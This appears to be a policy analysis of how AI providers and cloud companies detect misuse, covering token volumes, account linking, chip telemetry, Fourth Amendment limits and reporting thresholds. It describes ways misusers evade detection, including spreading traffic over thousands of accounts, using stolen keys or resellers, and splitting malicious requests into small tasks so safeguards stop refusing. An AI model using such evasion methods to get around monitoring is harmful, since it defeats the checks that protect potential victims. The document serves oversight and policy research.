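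An operation could still stand out if it were much larger than any on record. The dating-app fraud would have to be about 1,100 times as large, with around 27 million people in conversation, to reach 1.6% of the reference provider's volume. Summarising the messages of a billion SIM cards would take enough inference to show in a day.

The provider still couldn't tell from its total what had caused the increase. By Pichai's figures, one of Google's top customers could account for 2.5% of the reference provider's volume, so a single lawful company switching providers would cause a larger jump than the 14-day test requires. The bill would also make an operation that summarised a billion SIM cards hard to miss. It would be about $420,000 a day at the $0.12 per million tokens that agentic customers were paying on OpenRouter in November, and $8 million a day at the price of the Zero Energy runs.

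## What shows in a single account, and how were known cases found?

An operation too small to notice in a provider's total usage can be obvious when usage is broken down by customer. At the upper estimate for the 2025 cyber campaign, a single account would have used tokens at eight times the rate of a customer that uses a trillion a year.

Besides volume, an account's records show how fast and at what hours it sends requests, how often the model uses tools, how the customer pays and which network addresses the requests come from. Most of these signs mean little on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that asked about American people and federal buildings, and drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users were mostly active during business hours in mainland China and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.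 But Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share Beijing's time zone, and plenty of ordinary people use VPNs. A better clue, visible only in the prompts, was that the users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones.

### Sorting accounts by behaviour

OpenRouter's method for separating agents from people is a good public example of what can be done with account-level data. It gives each API key a score from 0 to 1 based on seven weighted signals, including the frequency of tool calls, the time between requests and the number of turns per request. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed.

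Suppose all seven signals had equal weight and each was simply present or absent, which is probably cruder than the real method. A key with four of the signals would score 4/7, or 0.57, and count as agentic. With two or three it would count as mixed. With only one it would score 0.14 and count as human, so a person wouldn't be classed as an agent just for typing unusually fast.

The method separates human keys from agentic keys, and the two are used very differently. In October 2026, human keys averaged 6 turns per conversation, against 112 for agentic keys. The typical gap between requests was more than five times as long for human keys.

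Labelling a key as human or agentic doesn't identify misuse, because the signals measure how the key is used and not what the work is for. OpenRouter warns that the labels don't show who is behind a key either, since a person could be closely supervising an agentic one. The attackers in the 2025 campaign told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms, and according to Anthropic they relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools. A real security firm using the same tools on a client's network would have much the same gaps, turns and tool calls, so both would count as agentic. The influenza researcher and a medical student revising for an exam would probably both count as human.

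Anthropic used the campaign's request rate only as evidence that Claude had done most of the work without a person directing it. An honest company's agents send requests just as fast. High request rates have also become much more common since then. Agentic keys' share of OpenRouter's tokens has grown from 19% in December 2025 to more than half now.

### Most heavy users are innocent

A provider could ignore behaviour and simply investigate its busiest customers. Suppose it has a million customers, 20 of whom are heavy misusers, and a rule that flags the busiest 5,000 accounts catches 15 of the 20:

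Share of flagged accounts that are misusers = 15 ÷ 5,000 = 0.3%

The other 4,985 flagged accounts belong to lawful customers. The rule wrongly flags only 0.5% of lawful customers, but there are 50,000 times as many of them as heavy misusers. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to misusers, the rule could wrongly flag only 15 of the million customers.

The rule still gives investigators a useful place to start, because a flagged account is 150 times as likely as a random one to belong to a heavy misuser. If each check took half an hour, 5,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working for a month.

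Checking the text of the flagged accounts improves the result a lot. Suppose an automatic content check catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers. The provider could run it on only the busiest 5,000 accounts or on all accounts. To compare the two, suppose there are also 1,000 misusers with ordinary volume.

| Method | Accounts flagged | Misusers caught | Share that are misusers |
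|---|---|---|---|
| Volume only | 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% |
| Volume, then content | about 62 | 12 | 19% |
| Content check on everyone | about 10,800 | 816 | 7.5% |

Checking content only in high-volume accounts makes the alarms more reliable, but it misses every misuser with ordinary volume. Checking content in all accounts catches 68 times as many misusers, but produces far more false alarms. These numbers are all assumptions, but the tradeoff doesn't depend much on them as long as most misusers have low volume.

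The cases described so far suggest that most are. Google's 5,000th-largest customer by use uses about 60 million tokens a day, if use keeps falling with rank as it does between roughly the 500th and 2,000th. At that cut-off, the rule would flag the 2025 campaign at its peak, the dating-app studio, and an agent searching for software flaws around the clock, if each used a single account. It would miss the weapons software team, the influenza researcher and nearly all of the influence operations.

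It would also flag many software companies. Six or seven of the 112-step jobs a day would pass 60 million tokens, and a few programmers could easily run that many. Security firms are even harder to tell apart from attackers, because they use agents to search for the same flaws.

Some evidence also suggests that the scale of an attacker's activity is a poor guide to the danger. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts in their study a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of hacking techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score, so it explained about 7% of the variation. The group behind the 2025 campaign scored 100 and used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors used. Several low-risk actors used more than 30. The group was unusual in how it had an agent chain the techniques together.

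This evidence is indirect because the study counted techniques rather than tokens. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, so the study also can't show how well any of these measures would separate misusers from ordinary customers.

### What happens when traffic is spread out

Flagging the busiest accounts works only if each misuser keeps most of their traffic in one account, which the distillation campaigns did not do. The table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day, calculated from figures in Anthropic's September report.

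| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | over 3 million | 273 | 10 days | 280–1,100 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

Zhipu's figure is a range because Anthropic links the 273 accounts most clearly to only one part of the work, about 770,000 of the exchanges. All of these figures are averages, so some accounts may have been much busier.

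A person at a typical pace would need about 11 hours to send 860 requests, while a typical agent would need two hours. An account with 860 exchanges could therefore belong to a programmer on a busy day. Moonshot's accounts averaged about a quarter as many requests as the novices in the Active Site trial, who sent 23 prompts a day.

Each of Alibaba's accounts would have used between 3 million and 74 million tokens at the peak, depending on the size of the requests. The top of that range is just above the 60-million cut-off, and the bottom is far below it. If all the traffic had gone through one account, that account would have used tokens at 4 to 95 times the rate of a customer using a trillion a year.

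Some misusers leave almost no account history to compare. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used ChatGPT to improve its malware and abandoned each account after one use.

### Stolen keys, resellers and missing records

Attackers steal API keys from large lawful customers, so a provider that investigated those customers once and then trusted them would reduce false alarms but could miss this misuse. Anthropic points out that the thief gets free computing and that the provider's records show the activity as the key owner's. One criminal group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist rotated between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

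How much a stolen key stands out depends on how much its owner normally uses. An attacker working at the pace of the Zero Energy runs uses about 114 million tokens a day. If the key belongs to a company whose use is around a billion tokens a day and normally varies by 10%, the attacker adds 11%, which looks like a slightly busy day. If the owner normally uses 10 million a day, the account's use rises to about twelve times its normal level. Providers could probably catch many thefts from small customers by comparing each account with its own past use, but an attacker with a large company's key could stay hidden for longer.

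The reseller's account behind the one-hour grant application combined so many customers' use that its hours, speed and volume didn't describe any one of them. Anthropic had other signs that something was wrong. Someone had created the account from a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and the operator logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Those signs revealed a reseller, but only the text showed that one customer was working on a virus.

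Sometimes there is no text to examine. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude through a service that retained no data. Anthropic discovered the platform after its biology classifier, a program that checks requests for dangerous content, blocked a grant application that would normally have gone through the platform, so the discovery may have depended on a mistake. The platform's developers used Claude through other accounts, so Anthropic could also examine their own work. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data.

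### Linking the accounts

The best way to deal with traffic spread across many accounts is to work out which accounts belong together and judge them as a group. In February 2026, Anthropic described how it had done this for the earlier distillation campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace them to specific researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, and the request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

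Shared traits are useful because each additional one makes a coincidence much less likely. If a provider has a million customers and one in 1,000 has a particular trait, about 1,000 customers will have it. If a second, unrelated trait is equally rare, only about one customer will have both, so a group of 3,500 accounts with both is almost certainly not a coincidence. Real traits are less independent than this, since someone who hides their location is also more likely to use a disposable email address. A provider therefore needs more shared traits than it would if they were independent.

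Spreading traffic evenly across accounts can make them easier to link. Ordinary customers differ widely in how much and when they use a model, so hundreds of accounts with the same usage pattern look unusual even if each one has little traffic.

Linking accounts shows that the same person or group probably runs them, but not that anyone is misusing them. A university's accounts may also share a payment method, a network and working hours. The group behind the Russian drone-swarm software had nine accounts, and eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. A provider that had linked all nine by metadata would still have had to find the one used for the drone software.

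So the provider usually needs to compare the text as well. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable from one customer, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The provider usually needs to compare text when a user divides work into pieces, too. In one Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development tasks across later sessions.

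A group of accounts can also serve more than one customer. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Adding up all the traffic of such a network overestimates the size of the campaign, and banning the network probably cuts off people who only wanted cheap access to Claude.

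### How providers found the known cases

Anthropic's September report describes how discovery began in 14 of its cases. The table also includes the 2025 campaign, the February distillation campaigns and the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.

| Case | What led to the discovery | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Virus grant application on the covert research platform | A biology classifier blocked a request | Content |
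| Propaganda on Central African radio | Tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian operations | Outside tip |
| Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban | Outside tip |
| Malaysian election platform; Russian state-media desks | "Internal detections" | Not specified |
| French agency's fake news sites | Continuing investigations into influence operations in the region | Investigation |
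| Influence operations linked to Iranian state bodies, the Awami League, the People's Mojahedin and the UAE | Internal investigations | Investigation |
| Yemeni rockets, anti-torpedo system, drone swarm, air-defence targeting | Internal investigations into suspected weapons work | Investigation |
| 2025 cyber campaign | The "sustained nature of the attack" | Activity over time |
| February distillation campaigns | Unusual volume, structure and focus of prompts; attribution through metadata | Content, volume and metadata |
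| 832 banned cyber accounts | Automated safeguards and investigations | Mixed |

None of the 14 case descriptions lists the amount of inference as the trigger. Volume may still have played a part, because "internal investigation" could include looking into a suspiciously busy account. Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the surveillance operations or the 2026 cyber operations, some of which were among the heaviest users of inference. It says that influence operators' planning and writing tasks "produce signals that our systems are trained to detect", which suggests that content matters most for detecting that kind of misuse.

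The 2025 campaign is the known case most likely to have been discovered through its volume of requests. But "sustained" could mean that the attackers kept sending suspicious requests until a content check caught enough of them. Anthropic said at the time only that it had detected suspicious activity, which later investigation identified as espionage. After detecting the activity, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

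Content from one little-used account can expose an operation that runs most of its inference elsewhere. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit status reports. Those reports described work involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's report also describes Cambodian scam workers who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

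Other discoveries came from outside the provider's records. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to a group of ChatGPT users because they reposted the group's material and quoted the same post within hours of the group doing so.

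### Cases nobody found

These cases include only misusers whom someone detected, so they are a poor guide to misuse in general. Suppose there were 100 heavy misusers and 10,000 light ones, and a provider caught half of the heavy ones and 2% of the light ones. It would know of 50 heavy and 200 light misusers. Heavy misuse would make up 20% of known cases but only about 1% of all cases.

The bias could also go the other way if providers search mainly by content, because they would find people who describe their plans openly and miss larger operations that look like ordinary business. Anthropic warns that people who state a malicious intent are often less sophisticated. It also selected the cases it published for being notable or new, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse".

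The two outside tips provide a small independent check on Anthropic's detection. In both cases someone else noticed the operation first, so Anthropic's own systems had either missed it or not yet caught it. This shows that a provider doesn't catch everything, but two cases are far too few to estimate how much it misses.

### What text and volume can each reveal

Sorting the cases by what could have exposed them is more useful than sorting them by size. The last column assumes the provider has already linked the accounts.

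| Misuse | Text of the requests | Volume of one account | Volume of linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus grant application | Yes, if the classifier covers the subject | No | No |
| Propaganda and fake news | Often | No | No |
| Building a surveillance platform | Yes, if someone reads the design | No | No |
| 2025 cyber campaign | Partly, since single tasks looked legitimate | Possibly, at its peak | Probably |
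| Alibaba's distillation | Yes, from the repeated instruction | Barely | Yes |
| Dating-app fraud | Not from any single exchange | Only if it used few accounts | Yes, but it would look like a lawful companion app |
| Moonshot's relay of customers' requests | Rarely | No | Possibly |
| Attack with a large company's stolen key | Often | No | No |
| Expert who lacks one fact | Perhaps | No | No |

Content is the main way to find weapons-related requests, propaganda and the building of surveillance tools, because they use so little inference. Distillation is the clearest case where content and volume both help. The repeated instruction shows what the requests are for, and their combined volume shows that someone is collecting answers on an industrial scale. Large cyber campaigns may also be visible in both content and volume, but a short intrusion will usually be visible only in its text.

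Volume alone identifies very little. It can draw attention to a case like the dating-app fraud, but the evidence of deception may be in the app's advertising and not in any of its requests.

Some misuse shows in neither the text of requests nor their volume. An expert's careful question can look like ordinary science, and a system that runs on the user's own computers sends the provider nothing. Distillation can be invisible in both, too. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, through apps and routing services that saved and sold the conversations, so neither the text nor the volume of their requests would have shown Anthropic that a rival was collecting training data.

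## What can a cloud company see when it only rents out the chips?

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own sends nothing to a model provider, but they usually have to rent the chips. The cloud company that owns them then has the main outside record of the work.

### What the records contain

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies could help governments enforce rules on advanced AI. They used published privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies to work out what the companies already record.

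| Kind of record | Examples | Do companies already collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting, if the details are genuine |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Linked machines | Power draw, network traffic | Yes | Which machines are working together |
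| Individual chips | How busy the processor and memory are | Some do | How much computing the customer did, and how steadily |
| The job itself | Code, data, model | No | What the work is for |

Billing records are the most reliable because they are hard for customers to alter. Readings from individual chips are harder to get when a customer rents a "bare-metal" machine, on which the customer controls all the software.

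### From records to a job's size and type

Heim and colleagues argue that the first four kinds of record are enough to estimate how much computing a job took and what type of job it was. The amount is the easier part:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed. Utilisation, the share of that peak the customer really uses, can be measured or assumed. If a customer rented 64 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each for ten days and used 30% of it, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. No single job could have used more than that total, so the company can rule out a very large training run without knowing what the customer did.

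To identify the type of job, the company would first check what hardware each customer rents. In 2024, only a customer with tens of thousands of closely linked chips could efficiently train a leading model, so the company could ignore nearly everyone else. It would then look at how the remaining customers used their chips. Large training runs should show fairly constant utilisation, regular traffic patterns between machines and little traffic with the outside world. The company could train a classifier on known jobs, ask customers to declare what they were running, and investigate when a declaration didn't match the classifier's result.

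This argument is good for large training runs, which Heim and colleagues mainly wanted to find, but much weaker for misuse of a finished model. They accept that a company can't currently check a customer's code or data, or which model the customer is running, without seeing confidential content. Their first step also excludes small customers, and most of the misuse described so far would use little compute.

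### Why training stands out

In a training step, the model processes some text (the forward pass), then the software calculates how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and updates the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training needs roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 2 for inference.

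The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results before the next step. Inference has no fixed rhythm, because the software adds and removes users' requests all the time. Utilisation is a less dependable clue. It usually varies during inference because demand varies, but a company working through a long queue of documents could keep its chips as busy as a training run would.

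Several tests in 2026 found that these differences are easy to detect when nobody tries to hide them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Its classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. When trained on eight of the chip models, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on the one left out.

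The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work as training. These errors matter more in a real data center than in the test, where most of the runs were training. If a cloud company checked 10,000 jobs and only 100 of them were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 training jobs and wrongly flag about 303 others, so three in four flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if companies had to report the results to a regulator.

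The other two tests measured power from outside the chip, so they don't depend on software that the operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The test covered only one chip, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters.

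Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole facility's power draw. In simulated power data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, constantly monitoring a facility would produce about three false alarms a day, though combining a day's readings can reduce the number. Kimpson and colleagues note that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. All three studies found that deliberate disguise can make training harder to detect.

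### Two inference jobs can look the same

None of these tests involved separating harmful from harmless inference, and there is little reason to think that would work. A model does essentially the same arithmetic whatever the words mean. Suppose a health service summarised the records of 25 million patients and a security service summarised the messages of 25 million citizens. If both used the same model and the same number of tokens per person, their chips could draw the same power, be equally busy and send the same amount of data over the network.

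Finer measurements can reveal more about the type of inference. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, but its detailed monitoring makes the job take 13 to 54 times as long. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy at telling ten model designs apart. Most users of a popular open-weight model are lawful, so knowing its design wouldn't single out criminals, as it would if only criminals used the model.

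The length and timing of requests could also suggest whether a customer is running agents or a chatbot, but that wouldn't identify misuse, just as OpenRouter's labels for API keys don't.

In some cases, a cloud company might still learn what a job was about by measuring which parts of a model process each token. Many large models send each token through only some of their parts, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the parts each token activated. But a company that did this would in effect be reading the customer's text, so it would face much the same legal problems as opening the files.

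Even training and inference may become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that their signatures could converge as the workloads become more alike. It also finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference compute.

### How small the jobs are

The upper estimate for the 2025 cyber campaign was 22 billion tokens a day. If the attackers had rented chips and run a model with 100 billion active parameters, the usual rule would give:

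2 × 10¹¹ × 22 × 10⁹ = 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Without caching, that is about 170 chips working for a day. The 22 to 45 chips estimated earlier for heavily cached work would fit in three to six servers of eight chips each. With the same caching, the companies that serve models through OpenRouter would need an average of 270 to 540 chips each for that traffic. A cloud company would probably see the attackers as an ordinary small customer.

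An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the best-known training threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The table compares such a run with several kinds of misuse, all without caching, assuming 100 billion active parameters for cyber work and 30 billion for summaries.

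| Activity | FLOP | Chips needed to finish in one day | Times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intrusion, at the median Zero Energy token count | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.6 | 7 million |
| Thirty such intrusions | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 17 | 230,000 |
| One day of the 2025 campaign, upper estimate | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 170 | 23,000 |
| One day of summaries for all of Mali's SIM cards | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 200 | 19,000 |
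| One day of summaries for a billion SIM cards | 2.1 × 10²³ | 8,100 | 480 |

At its upper estimate, the campaign would take 62 years to use as much computing as one training run at the threshold. Thirty intrusions would keep a single eight-chip server busy for about two days. A weaker open-weight model might need more tokens, but even a hundred times as many would leave the cyber rows far below the threshold.

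The hypothetical system that summarises the messages of a billion people, by contrast, would run on 8,100 rented chips and pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 months. A cloud company would know a customer of that size well, but it still couldn't tell from the chips whether the customer was watching a population or running a popular chatbot.

### Work that a customer splits up

A customer could stay below a threshold by dividing a large job into smaller ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect this for training. They make five assumptions:

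- Fewer than ten cloud companies can support the training of a leading model.
- Those companies can record the computing, network traffic and duration of each job without reading its content.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. The first marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines passes a limit. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for the total, a hundredth of the reporting threshold, so that the method also catches pieces of a larger run. The second stage adds up each customer's marked jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and also jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data. If the combined total passes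 10²⁶ FLOP, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the customer is inspected.

Seferis and Fist did not test this method on real or simulated jobs. They reason that it should work because disguising a training run can't reduce the computing it needs, and because the parts of a run have to keep exchanging updates. In experiments with small models, researchers have cut that communication about 500-fold, but Seferis and Fist expect what remains to be noticeable at the scale of a leading model. They acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts exchanged almost no data.

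Inference can usually be split into independent jobs. An agent attacking one organisation needs nothing from an agent attacking another, and one person's messages can be summarised without anyone else's. These jobs share little more than a list of tasks, so a cloud company can't tell from the traffic between them that they belong together.

Most of the five assumptions also fit inference badly. Many more than ten companies can rent out a single server. The deadline matters for training because a half-trained model is worth little, but an attacker benefits from each intrusion as soon as it succeeds. So an operation can run slowly or stop halfway and still do harm.

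Companies could still add up a customer's inference use if they knew which accounts belonged to that customer, but the totals would usually be too small to matter. At the upper estimate for the 2025 campaign, a single job would take about 227 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The campaign would come closer to the speed limit of about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (the rate needed to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in three years), but would still run at only a twentieth of it. The system for a billion SIM cards would exceed both limits, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in five days, but so would a large lawful inference service.

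### Legal limits on looking further

To learn what a job is for, a cloud company would have to examine its content. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, explains why this is difficult at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest American cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys. All three companies offer confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a job so that even the cloud company can't read the data while the chips process it. Amazon's terms bar it from using customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit.

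If the American government ordered companies to look anyway, the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, could apply. It restricts the government, not private companies, so it matters who decides to search. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies are not government agents when they voluntarily scan for child abuse images, even though the law makes them report any they find. Lu thinks a duty to report known misuse would probably be upheld for the same reason. A duty to search customers' data would be more vulnerable to challenge, because companies don't currently do this for their own purposes.

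If software flags a job as suspicious and no employee checks it, officials who then open the files may be searching further than the company did. American appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant in such cases.

Legal protection also depends on the type of data. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the numbers a person dials, because the caller voluntarily gives them to the telephone company. Lu reasons that records of chips and hours are similar and probably aren't protected, while encrypted content probably is. Courts haven't settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create a right to privacy by itself.

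A later ruling strengthened the case for protecting content. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they obtained a man's location history from Google. ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Justice Kagan compared such data to emails, photographs and documents. According to SC Media's *Supreme Court limits geofence search warrants, bolsters privacy rights* (2026), the 6–3 decision means that police need a warrant for location history even though a company holds it. The ruling probably doesn't change how the law treats chip-hours, which reveal much less about a person's life, but it makes it riskier to assume that officials can access everything in a company's records.

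American officials could therefore probably obtain usage records without a warrant, but they would learn little from them about what a job is for. To read the content, they would usually need a warrant, which requires probable cause, and a usage pattern shared with many lawful customers is unlikely to provide it. They would need another lead, such as an internet address from a victim's logs. The cloud company's records would then be much more useful, because they could show who was renting the machine at the time and how they paid.

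Even a valid warrant may not produce readable text if the customer holds the only key. A law could require companies to build a way around their own encryption, but Lu argues that forcing them to write that code would probably be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. She sees less difficulty with requiring companies to report plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used and when. Requiring them to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes would be harder to defend, because that is a matter of opinion.

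## Would reporting rules on inference catch misuse, and for how long?

A law requiring companies to report their largest inference users would avoid most of these legal problems, because the reports would contain only plain facts about usage. But it would miss nearly all the misuse on record. At a threshold of 10 billion tokens a day, only Alibaba's distillation campaign clearly qualifies, and only if the provider has worked out that thousands of accounts belong to one customer.

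### What people have proposed

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests that cloud companies watch for unusually heavy inference and report it to a regulator once it passes some level above the total compute used to train the model. Authorized work and trusted customers would be exempt, and the regulator could investigate the rest.

Caputo doesn't say how far above the training compute the level should be, but even the lowest possible level is very high. Since training takes about three times as much computing per token, inference catches up only after three times as many tokens. Caputo puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens:

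3 × 15 trillion = 45 trillion tokens

At the upper estimate for the 2025 cyber campaign, a customer would take 5.6 years to use that many. A system that summarised the messages of a billion people would take 13 days. The level is so high partly because Caputo was mainly concerned with companies that improve a model's abilities through inference instead of training. Caputo also concedes that the scheme "might not work technically", because dangerous uses may not need extraordinary amounts of compute.

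An earlier paper, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), recommended that cloud companies verify the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks do, and refuse large amounts of compute to organisations on the US government's Entity List. It supported 10²⁶ training operations as the first threshold. Below that threshold, the government would collect regional totals of rented compute every six months.

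Heim and Egan also wanted companies to share information about customers approaching the threshold, in case those customers were splitting their work among several clouds. The companies could do this with private set intersection, a technique that shows two parties which names are on both their lists without revealing the rest.

Regulators could also test the model instead of monitoring the customer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests that they could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. A strict version would use the highest budget that the provider allows any customer. AISI's cyber tests showed that the budget matters a lot.

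Such tests can be expensive. At the price of the Zero Energy runs, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $2.3 million. The highest budget is also hard to determine, since a customer who reaches a limit can often start a new session. The results would show which models need strong safeguards, but not who is misusing them.

### What the law requires now

No American or European law seems to require reports on how much inference a customer uses. The main thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, are for training. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models does require developers to account for inference compute.

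The United States came closest to general identity checks in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that companies would also have had to report transactions that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. If a foreign attacker only ran an existing model, the company would have had to verify the attacker's identity but not file that report.

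The proposal never became a binding rule, as far as public records show. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reports. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, from the last days of Trump's first term.

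Chip exports have stricter rules. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required applicants for certain export licences to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The recipient of the chips also has to screen its customers.

A much broader rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. Law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that since 2009, the bureau had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American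 arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already provide this computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centers. This unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units:

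12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Without caching, that many chips could process nearly 100 billion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion active parameters. At the upper estimate, the 2025 campaign needs at most 170 chips, and daily summaries for all of Mali's SIM cards need about 200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of concern. The rule could slow a Chinese company that wanted to do such work on a very large scale. But whether it applies depends on where a customer is headquartered and how many chips the customer can use, and it doesn't require anyone to report what the chips are doing. Most criminal groups would be far too small for the rule to affect them.

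### A threshold of 10 billion tokens a day

Suppose instead that every provider had to report each customer that used more than 10 billion tokens in a day, which is 0.025% of the reference provider's volume. The table applies this rule to the earlier estimates and counts all the accounts in an operation as one customer.

| Misuse | Tokens a day | Share of the threshold | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
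| Virus research grant application | 0.2–5 million | 0.002–0.05% | No |
| Influenza researcher | 0.8–21 million | 0.008–0.2% | No |
| Writing malware | 9.5 million | 0.1% | No |
| Investigations of religious groups | 14 million | 0.1% | No |
| Weapons software team | 28 million | 0.3% | No |
| 8,913 fake news articles, if all in one day | 31 million | 0.3% | No |
| One intrusion into a hardened network | 73 million | 0.7% | No |
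| Attack on 30 AI companies | 550 million | 5.5% | No |
| Dating-app fraud | 590 million | 6% | No |
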